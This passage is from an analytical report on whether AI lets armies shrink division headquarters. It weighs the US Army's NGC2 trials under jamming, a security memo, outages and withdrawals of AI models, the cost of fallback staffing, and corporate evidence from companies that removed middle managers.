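| A model | The supplier or a government withdraws it, or an update breaks it | Drafting, summaries and AI agents | Shared maps, chat, databases |

False data is the hardest of these failures to notice. If an intruder marks 12 broken fuel trucks as working, the software will keep producing fuel estimates, and only someone who has spoken to the workshop will doubt them.

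Some of the reductions in personnel also depend directly on the network. Major General Ellis said in a press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), that members of the 4th Infantry Division's staff no longer wanted to take as many people forward because they could talk to colleagues elsewhere.

### Computers in the vehicles

The Army's technical solution to lost links is to carry some of the computing with the headquarters. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes a system of hubs and spokes. A hub is a vehicle with computers that can run applications locally when the link to the cloud fails. Spokes are other vehicles, such as tanks, that connect to a hub and use its applications.

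A hub's hardware limits the size of the AI model it can run. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the values it learned in training) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. One with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes. That takes a server with about eight of the largest AI chips, which can draw about ten kilowatts, not counting cooling. A vehicle could carry such a server, but the generator needed to power it would make the vehicle easier to find.

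A cut-off staff would therefore probably fall back on a smaller and weaker model. Bailey and Walker do not say whether the hubs can run a language model good enough to draft an order. At the time of Ellis's briefing, the division sent drone video to the cloud, where the people using its AI models collected it. Unless the hubs have since taken over that job, losing the uplink would stop the AI from recognising targets in new video.

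A hub is also a valuable target. The main hub at Ivy Mass was Ellis's own armoured vehicle, so one drone could have killed the general and destroyed the computers that the spokes relied on. A second hub would reduce that risk but add cost. According to figures in GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), 89 per cent of the $3.3 billion requested for NGC2 in 2026 was for communications links and computing infrastructure. The rest was for the software and data layers, which contain most of the AI.

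Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the programme, said it was simpler to give higher headquarters the software than to supply front-line units with radios and vehicle computers, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). A headquarters that receives its AI applications before its hubs will depend heavily on its links until the hubs arrive. That could take a long time, since the general whose formation is fielding NGC2 said the timetable depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

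### What happened under jamming

A cavalry squadron of the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a denied environment during an exercise in early 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026). In Chomsky's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems*, the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, says that simulated jamming cut it off from the division's cloud. Encouragingly for an early test, the squadron could still track the battle and carry out its tasks, and its data merged with the division's again when the link returned.

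But a squadron carrying out its tasks has an easier job than a division staff planning the next operation. GAO also reports that Army testers found the communications links resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity" in an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February. They left it to later events to show how the data layer and the cloud work together when links are poor.

Ivy Mass in May was much harsher. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* describes eleven cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers attacking the division's network. The attacks were real except for GPS jamming, which other devices imitated because domestic restrictions ruled it out.

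The opposing force did best when it jammed the division only partly. Soldiers who lost a link completely suspected jamming and switched on equipment to locate the source, but those with a slow, unreliable link assumed their own equipment was faulty and spent their time trying to fix it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said this doubt was more useful to him than shutting the network down. Partial jamming would probably hurt a small staff more than a large one, because two people looking for a fault are a fifth of a ten-person node but only a fifteenth of a thirty-person node.

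The Army is developing algorithms for NGC2 that should help tell jamming from an ordinary fault. But Ellis said, "We're not going to tech our way out of this problem," and pointed to simple tactics such as moving to higher ground.

Project Convergence Capstone 6, in July, added desert heat and a professional opposing force. The division used its systems for nine days without a break, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Welch told an audience afterwards that connectivity had stayed strong under persistent attack, but that the heat had exposed a weakness in the power supply (AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem*, 2026). Soldiers, however, told DefenseScoop that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data they needed. A few soldiers kept antennas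 working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

Both accounts could be true. The Army wants NGC2 to switch automatically from a primary link to an alternate, then a contingency and finally an emergency one, according to Breaking Defense's *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert* (2026). Such a network can keep most of a division connected while individual vehicles drop out, but a small node still depends on its own connection.

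Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers also kept maps on whiteboards, but only because they were still learning to use their new tablets. They may stop keeping this backup once they know the tablets well. *'California jammin'* (2026) reports that Captain Jake Thomas, who runs information warfare for the opposing force at the same training centre, has seen "an over-reliance on technology" many times among visiting brigades.

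The exercise's simulation, which represented the neighbouring divisions and some of the corps's assets, also lacked a full model of attacks such as jamming. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, reports that the Army hopes to add a fuller one by the next experiment.

None of the published results shows how much of its normal work a reduced staff can do when cut off, which is the figure that matters most for staff cuts. The closest evidence is a claim from a supplier, Onebrief, whose chief executive says its software turned hours of planning into minutes "even in the most constrained environments". *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes*, published by Onebrief, describes planners working from a displaced command post with a slow connection, so it doesn't show what they could do with no connection.

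### The Army's security memo

An intrusion may be harder to notice than jamming because the service can keep running. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote an internal assessment of the NGC2 prototype. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports the main findings. Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did. Outside companies' applications were running on the system without an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessing.

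Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, adds that Chiulli criticised an apparent rush to add capabilities without proper oversight.

In *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had flaws. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Axios reports that by the summer of 2026 the Army was scanning every application before and during use. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly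 and isolated it automatically.

These improvements are plausible, and the memo describes an early prototype. But the evidence for the repairs comes from the people responsible for the system, and GAO's account of the early 2026 tests lists a review of the system's vulnerabilities as work still to be done. Isolating an application also means the staff can't use it while investigators examine it. If it calculates fuel, someone has to do those calculations by hand.

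### Losses in real wars

Russia opened its full-scale invasion of Ukraine with a cyberattack. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before its troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, whose customers included the Ukrainian military. A senior Ukrainian cyber official, Victor Zhora, first described a huge loss of communications, but later said that the military had used the network mainly as a backup to landlines. If so, having landlines prevented much of the damage.

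Ukraine then came to depend on Starlink. On 24 July 2025 a software failure at SpaceX, which runs Starlink, took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours without any enemy action. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that Starlink failed along the whole front and that units had to fly missions without live video. NGC2 also uses Starlink, according to The Washington Times (2026), though as one of several links.

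In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. These were commercial sites, and the strikes are not known to have interrupted a military headquarters, but they show why a staff should not rely on a model that runs in only one region.

### When a government or supplier withdraws the model

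On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to Fortune (2026). Its older models kept working. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* mentions a 90-minute ultimatum. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that selected American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and that Fable 5 was publicly available again by 1 July.

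No military unit is publicly known to have lost service. The two models had been out for only three days, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, which kept its products out of most defence work. The most likely exception is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department and was reportedly using Mythos in cyber operations with help from Anthropic's engineers. It is not publicly known whether the agency lost access in June.

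For a military staff, the earlier dispute is the more useful warning. According to eWeek, US special forces used Anthropic's Claude in January 2026 during the raid to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. In February President Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude. A judge blocked the ban in March, but an appeals court sided with the military in April. A staff that had built its procedures around Claude would have had to prepare for losing access, regaining it and losing it again within three months.

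America's allies are more exposed, because the June order restricted access by nationality. A British or Australian headquarters using one of those models would have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Lawfare doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, but a staff mid-operation cannot wait for a court to decide.

An army can protect itself against a supplier withdrawing its model by keeping a copy on its own computers, although the copy would fall behind newer versions. According to Tech Policy Press, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep their leading models on servers in the United States and sell only access to them. A second supplier is another safeguard, if the staff has already tested its agents and procedures with that supplier's model.

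NGC2 had 45 applications by August 2026, so the Army could probably lose one without much trouble. But all of them are meant to draw on a common data layer led by Anduril, which would be harder to replace.

Satellite links can disappear in the same way. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut Starlink coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022, leaving troops without drone video. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

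### Why an average of 85 per cent misleads

Suppose a reduced staff with AI does all its normal work when its links are up and a quarter of it when they are down. If they are down a fifth of the time, its average output is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 25% = 85%

This loss is more serious than it looks, because an enemy will try to jam the division when the boats enter the water. Suppose the enemy attacks during a tenth of all hours, and the links are down for 80 per cent of those hours. If the links are down for a fifth of all hours overall, they are down for about 13 per cent of the remaining hours. The table compares this staff with a larger one without AI, which can still do 60 per cent of its work when it loses its links.

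| Staff | Average output | Quiet hours | Hours under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with AI (25% when cut off) | 85% | 90% | 40% |
| Larger, without AI (60% when cut off) | 92% | 95% | 68% |

The two averages are only seven points apart, but the gap during an attack is 28 points. The need for staff work also rises during an attack. If that need doubles, the small staff meets only a fifth of it.

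The length of each outage also matters. Links that fail for 12 minutes in every hour and links that fail for two days in every ten are both down a fifth of the time. A staff can postpone most work for 12 minutes, but during a two-day outage the crossing may succeed or fail without the staff's help.

All these rates are invented, and AI could raise the small staff's output above 100 per cent while the links work. If the staff used that time to prepare orders for several possible enemy moves, it would have less to do when the links failed.

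### Two people for every post

When two people share a round-the-clock post and one becomes a casualty, the other cannot stay awake for both shifts, so the post is empty for part of each day. The work of the post stops altogether if both are lost.

A node might have specialists in four fields, each of whom has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming a casualty.

| People in each field | Total | Chance that every field still has someone | Chance that every field can still cover day and night |
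|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 66% | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 96% | 43% |
| 3 | 12 | Over 99% | 89% |

With two people per field, the node covers every field around the clock only if all eight survive, which has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸). A third person in each field doubles that chance, but the extra people help much less if everyone sits in one tent.

AI could reduce the number of staff a headquarters needs, as long as the AI is working. An agent could watch incoming reports at night and wake the logistics officer only when something needed a decision, so one person might cover a post that used to take two. But if jamming cuts off the agent at three in the morning, that officer has to take over after a few hours' sleep, with nobody to relieve him in the morning.

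### What fallbacks cost

Suppose the division cuts its headquarters from 580 people to 400 because of AI, saving 180 posts. It could prepare for outages in three ways, each of which uses up some of the saving.

A backup staff at another site could take over if the main headquarters lost power, people or its connection. Filling 20 essential posts with three people each would take 60 people. They could be reservists, like the detachments the Army created after 2013, if a war allowed time to call them up. A backup staff would help little if the enemy jammed the forward brigades' communications, because neither site could then reach them.

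Drills with paper maps and voice radio keep manual skills from fading and need no extra posts. But if all 400 people drilled two days a month, the drills would take about a tenth of their working time, equal to 40 full-time people. Even with drills, 400 people could not work by hand as fast as 580 could.

The division could also let its brigades make more decisions themselves when they lose contact. This works well for choices within one brigade's area, such as when to send the next boats, but badly when brigades compete for something the division controls. With equipment for only one bridge, for example, the division has to decide in advance which brigade keeps it if the links fail. The brigades would need their own planners, perhaps five in each of four brigades.

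To estimate what each fallback achieves, we assume that drills raise the cut-off staff's output from 25 to 40 per cent. We also assume that the reserve staff can take over during half the outages and then does 60 per cent of the normal work, and that the brigades can take on a quarter of the division's work.

| Fallback | People, or their time | Share of the 180 posts saved | Output in hours under attack |
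|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 40% |
| Manual drills | 40 (in time) | 22% | 52% |
| Reserve staff | 60 | 33% | 54% |
| Decisions passed to brigades | 20 | 11% | 60% |

On these guesses, passing decisions down to brigades takes the fewest posts and achieves the most, but the result depends on how much of the division's work a brigade can do. Brigades can probably do less of it in a river crossing, where they share bridges and artillery, than in a defence spread over a wide front. Passing decisions down and keeping a reserve staff would together take 80 posts, or 44 per cent of the saving. Two divisions could reduce that to 50 posts each by sharing one reserve staff, provided they did not both need it on the same night.

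A reserve staff that uses the same satellites and model as the main headquarters may lose them at the same time. Some of its 60 people would therefore need to be able to run the crossing with a paper map and a voice radio.

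## What happened in companies that removed middle managers

No army appears to have published results from a smaller headquarters that relies on AI, but companies have been removing layers of managers since at least the 1980s, and economists have studied them closely. Since 2024, some have given AI as their reason. Corporate experience is more useful for judging how flattening a headquarters would work than how shrinking it would, because many of the people companies removed supervised others, whereas a captain in a plans cell mostly produces analysis.

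### Span of control

The number of people who report directly to a manager, called the span of control, determines how many managers and layers an organisation needs. If each manager in a company of 4,096 workers has four direct reports, the company needs 1,024 first-line managers, another 256 to manage them, and so on up to one chief executive. Doubling the span to eight removes two layers and more than half of the managers.

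| Layer of management | Managers with four reports each | Managers with eight reports each |
|---|---|---|
| First, directly above the workers | 1,024 | 512 |
| Second | 256 | 64 |
| Third | 64 | 8 |
| Fourth | 16 | 1 |
| Fifth | 4 | |
| Sixth | 1 | |
| Total | 1,365 | 585 |

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and the investor Roelof Botha trace the idea to the Roman army. They write that eight soldiers shared a tent, ten tents made a century, six centuries made a cohort and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. They also write that a leader can manage three to eight people, although two of the spans in their example are ten.

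A manager with more direct reports has less time for each. One who spends 20 hours a week on direct reports can give five hours to each of four people, but only two and a half to each of eight. McGraw Hill's *The Flattening Management Trend in Today's Workplace* (2025) warns that managers of very large groups may become overworked. AI could free some of their time by taking over routine coordination. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, estimates that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, quotes him as saying that software can now handle that work. If he is right, AI might free up to 13 hours of a 40-hour week.

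The same trade-off affects warnings. In the six-layer company, a worker's warning must pass five managers to reach the chief executive, compared with three in the four-layer company. If each manager passes on 80 per cent of warnings, 33 per cent reach the top of the taller company (0.8⁵) and 51 per cent reach the top of the flatter one (0.8³). But if the flatter company's managers, who have twice as many direct reports, are so busy that they each pass on less than about 69 per cent, fewer warnings reach the top than in the taller company.

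### Flattening before AI

The best-known research on flattening is by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf, who studied about 300 large US companies between 1986 and 1999. They counted the positions between the chief executive and the lowest managers responsible for a unit's profits. The average fell about 27 per cent, from 1.58 to 1.15, while more executives came to report directly to the chief executive. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that managers at lower levels of flatter companies earned less than their counterparts in more hierarchical ones. The data cover only the top of each company, so they do not show what happened to the supervisors further down.

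In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), Wulf concluded from interviews with executives and a study of how they spent their time that flattened companies had more control and decision-making at the top. She also found some support, in how companies paid their managers, for the common assumption that removing layers lets junior people decide more. In related work with Maria Guadalupe and Hongyi Li, she found that the number of people reporting to the chief executive rose from about five in the mid-1980s to almost ten in the mid-2000s. About three quarters of the added posts went to heads of functions such as finance or law, who often centralise decisions that divisions used to make.

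A flattened division staff could change in the same way. If the captain who tracks bridging equipment briefs the general in person, the general hears bad news sooner but may also start deciding where each bridge section goes. AI makes this more tempting, because a general with a live display of every truck and boat can intervene in matters that a major used to settle.

Evidence on very flat organisations comes from start-ups. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) found that flatter video game start-ups tended to have more creative success, meaning novelty, but less commercial success. Lee did not assign start-ups to be flat or tall, so differences between their founders may explain some of this result. He told the World Economic Forum (2022) that without managers, employees can compete for projects until they come into conflict, and that people eventually leave.

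A division staff needs both kinds of success. It has to think of more than one way to cross a river, which a flat group may do well, and then get artillery, fuel trucks and bridging equipment down the same road in the right order. Lee's results suggest that flattening the group that develops courses of action would be less risky than flattening the group that turns the chosen course into an order.

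Several companies went further than removing a layer or two. Dorsey and Botha recount that the online shoe shop Zappos abolished management titles and lost many employees, and that the games company Valve found its structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Spotify organised its engineers into small independent squads but moved back towards conventional management as it grew. Dorsey and Botha think these experiments failed because nothing could replace managers in passing information around, and that AI now can.

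### What good managers add

In 2002, when Google had a few hundred employees, it removed its engineering managers to speed up the flow of ideas. It gave up within months because too many people were taking expense claims and personal disputes to Larry Page, one of the founders. AI could now handle the expense claims, but it would probably be less help with the disputes. Military staff sections have disputes too, especially when two of them need to use the same road.

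Researchers have also measured what managers add by comparing good ones with bad ones. Edward Lazear, Kathryn Shaw and Christopher Stanton (2015) followed about 24,000 workers and 2,000 bosses at a large service company that recorded each worker's output. Replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raised a team's output by more than adding one worker to a team of nine. Most of the benefit came from teaching workers skills they kept after changing bosses. At a large technology company, Mitchell Hoffman and Steven Tadelis (2021) found that employees left less often when their managers were good with people, but most other outcomes did not consistently improve.

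In a 2012 study of the computer games industry, Ethan Mollick found that differences between the middle managers who ran projects accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in games' revenue, compared with about 7 per cent for differences between the designers who came up with the ideas.

None of these studies shows what happens when a company removes a manager and nobody takes over. A bad manager may be worse than none, and if so, some of the gap between good and bad managers is damage that a company could avoid by cutting the post. The studies do suggest that an army should care a great deal about which colonels it keeps. Jim Storr's complaint about senior layers could apply to the worst section chiefs but not the best, who teach captains to write estimates and make sure the general hears them.

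### The cuts since 2024

The latest wave of management cuts began before most companies gave AI as a reason. In September 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told each of its main organisations to raise the ratio of workers to managers by at least 15 per cent within about six months. With the same number of workers, that means about 13 per cent fewer managers (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). CNBC reported that Google had 35 per cent fewer managers of very small teams in August 2025 than a year earlier, but many of those who lost the role stayed on as ordinary employees.

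In Germany, Volkswagen's supervisory board approved a restructuring plan in September 2026 that will remove more than 5,500 of about 21,500 management posts by the end of the decade. *Nu börjar AI även hota chefsjobben på storföretagen* (Colliander, 2026) also reports that Bayer and Deutsche Bahn are abolishing whole levels of management, and that people expect AI to speed up the trend.

| Company | What it announced or reported | Was AI the stated reason? |
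|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15% more workers per manager (2024); about 30,000 office jobs cut (October 2025 and January 2026) | Partly, and its leaders gave different accounts |
| Google | 35% fewer managers of very small teams (2025) | No, efficiency |
| Volkswagen | More than 5,500 management posts to go by about 2030 | No, restructuring |
| Block | More than 4,000 of over 10,000 jobs cut (February 2026) | Yes |
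| Cloudflare | About 20% of jobs cut (May 2026) | Largely |

Amazon's job cuts show how hard it is to establish why a company is cutting staff. When Amazon announced the first 14,000 cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources wrote that AI was changing business quickly and that the company needed fewer layers. Two days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by money or AI, at least for now, but by culture. Companies have an incentive to mention AI, because investors may prefer a firm that is automating to one that hired too many people.

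Surveys give a rough idea of how common flattening is. In one by Korn Ferry, a consulting firm that advises on company structure, about 41 per cent of 15,000 professionals said their employer had trimmed management layers in the past year. Goldman nevertheless describes the trend as "far from mainstream", with the biggest changes in technology companies that already have good digital systems. In another Korn Ferry survey, of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries, 55 per cent of managers felt exhausted and 39 per cent of workers felt disoriented because they had too few managers, according to a summary by InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. The figures are worrying, but some managers were exhausted before anyone cut their colleagues, and the summary does not compare companies that flattened with companies that did not.

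International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of US and UK workers had come across employees who returned after losing their jobs to AI, often asking for higher pay and more security. But the share of jobs that companies restored could be tiny, because 200 people in one office could all have come across the same returning employee.

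A clearer reversal involved customer service rather than management. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring human agents again. Klarna learned about the drop in quality within about a year because dissatisfied customers complain.

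### Block after its layoffs

Block, which owns Square and Cash App, is the most informative case because it named AI as the reason, cut deeply and publishes its results every quarter. On 26 February 2026 Dorsey announced that the company would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Amrita Ahuja, its chief financial and operating officer, pointed to Goose, an AI agent that Block had built and used for about 18 months. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports her claims that engineers' productivity had risen by 40 per cent since September and that a risk model that used to take three months to build had taken a fraction of that time.

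Others doubted that AI was the main cause. Block had grown to 13,000 people by late 2023 and had already cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* in The Block, an unrelated news site. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that the company's shares had lagged during the restructuring since 2024. Bersin (2026), in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*, cites Business Insider's interviews with seven employees, none of whom was clear on how the transformation would work. Dorsey admitted that Block had overhired during the pandemic, but said this only partly explained the cuts.

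Ahuja told sceptics to look at gross profit per employee, which was about $1 million in 2025 and which she expected to reach about $2 million in 2026. Most of that increase would come from the staff cut itself. Cutting 40 per cent of the staff raises the figure from $1 million to $1.67 million (1 / 0.6) even if AI contributes nothing, and the 18 per cent growth that Block forecast takes it to $1.97 million.

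Block kept growing after the layoffs. Its gross profit rose 24 per cent year on year in the quarter before them and 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Block now expects gross profit of $12.63 billion for the year, about 5 per cent more than it forecast in November 2025. In August, Dorsey said that the company was shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*), though that is his own assessment.

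These results are good evidence that Block could lose 4,000 people without immediately collapsing. They don't show how many of those people AI had replaced and how many Block had never needed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of the third quarter's rise in operating income to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew by 40 per cent to $19 billion. It also mentions rising loan losses and large provisions for legal claims. Nothing published links those problems to the layoffs. But lending brings in income quickly and losses later, so nine months is too short to judge whether Block still checks its borrowers as well as it did before the layoffs.

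Block did correct a few mistakes. Shopifreaks' *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (2026) reports that some people returned after managers argued for them. Those managers evidently knew something about the employees' work that whoever drew up the layoff list did not. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) quotes one returning employee whose dismissal the company blamed on a "clerical error". The four known rehires are about 0.1 per cent of those who left, though reporters could count only people who announced their return.

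Dorsey had defended making a single large cut by arguing that repeated cuts destroy morale and trust. In November 2026 Block cut more jobs in customer support, risk and training, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, the entertainment site Baller Alert's account of Business Insider's reporting. The notice to staff mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but not AI specifically.

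Block's plan for the people who remain is more radical than the layoffs. Dorsey and Botha want an AI "world model", a constantly updated picture of what everyone is doing, to provide the information that managers used to pass on. Specialists would build things, "directly responsible individuals" would each own a problem for a period such as 90 days, and "player-coaches" would develop people while doing the work themselves, with no permanent middle layer. Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work, so the plan is still a forecast. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports another forecast, Ahuja's expectation that companies will start listing AI agents on their organisation charts.

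### How AI changes coordination

Two studies directly measured how AI affects the way people work together. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues studied programmers on GitHub between 2022 and 2024. GitHub gave its coding assistant, Copilot, free to maintainers of the most popular open-source projects. The researchers compared maintainers who just qualified with otherwise similar ones who just missed out. With Copilot, the share of maintainers' activity spent on coding rose by about 12 per cent, and the share spent on managing projects fell by about 25 per cent. They also worked more on their own.

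The study measured how programmers divided their activity, so companies can't tell from it whether programmers needed less managing or were neglecting necessary coordination. On a military staff, some of the most valuable information comes up in conversations about something else. For example, a logistics captain who asks an engineer about road space may also learn that four bridge sections need repair. If an AI answers her question instead, she saves ten minutes but may never hear about the bridge sections.

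Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in 2024 with 776 professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. They developed product ideas alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Compared with ideas from individuals without AI, judges rated ideas from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher and ideas from individuals with AI 0.37 higher. On this task, one person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it.

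AI also made the specialists' proposals more alike. Without AI, technical people proposed mainly technical ideas and commercial people mainly commercial ones, but both groups proposed a balanced mixture when they used it. That helps an officer who has to cover two fields alone, but it is a drawback for a commander who wants separate estimates from the G-2 and the G-4, because two officers who consult the same model may lose the different outlooks that made it worth asking both. The experiment lasted about a day and used real business problems, but nobody had to carry out the ideas.

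### How far this applies to a headquarters

The findings about managers apply best to the colonels and lieutenant colonels who run staff sections and review their work, and less to the captains and majors in the plans cell. Dorsey and Botha call the Prussian General Staff "middle management before the term existed" because its officers moved information around and kept units aligned. But they also quote the Prussian reformer Scharnhorst, who wanted staff officers to "support incompetent Generals, providing the talents that might otherwise be wanting". He expected them to supply judgement, which a system for passing on information does not replace.

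The closest corporate counterparts of junior planners are analysts, lawyers and auditors, and Cloudflare, an internet security company, cut many of them. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that most of the people it laid off in May 2026 were "measurers", his term for a group that included middle managers, finance, legal and internal audit. He kept the "builders" and "sellers". Cloudflare's record revenue at the time is a poor test of the decision, because internal auditors mostly prevent losses, and a company that removes them may look healthier until something goes wrong. The Army made a similar choice when its 2014 design removed the division's red team.

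Block's plan also relies on conditions that a division in combat lacks. Block's employees work remotely, so their decisions and discussions already exist as text that an AI can read, whereas a captain may never write down her doubts about a battalion's vehicle report. Dorsey and Botha rely on payments to learn what customers want, and call money "the most honest signal in the world", but a division's most important information is about an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

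Companies find out sooner than military headquarters whether a cut was a mistake. At a Fortune conference that Rogelberg covered, Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice president, said that revenue growth is the ultimate measure of AI's value. A company can check its revenue every quarter, but a peacetime headquarters has no equivalent measure. It can count orders and briefings, but a staff may produce these faster because no one is left to object. Exercises with planted errors are the closest substitute.

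An army can also bring back experienced staff for the first few years after a cut. It cannot recruit experienced planners from a competitor, but most officers who lose a staff post stay in uniform, so it can order them back, whereas Block had to persuade its former employees to return. An army that wanted to keep this option could leave the posts vacant instead of abolishing them, record who had held them and recall those officers if the smaller staff did badly in exercises. Recall becomes less useful each year as those officers retire or forget the work, and it does not give captains the experience they would have gained in the posts.
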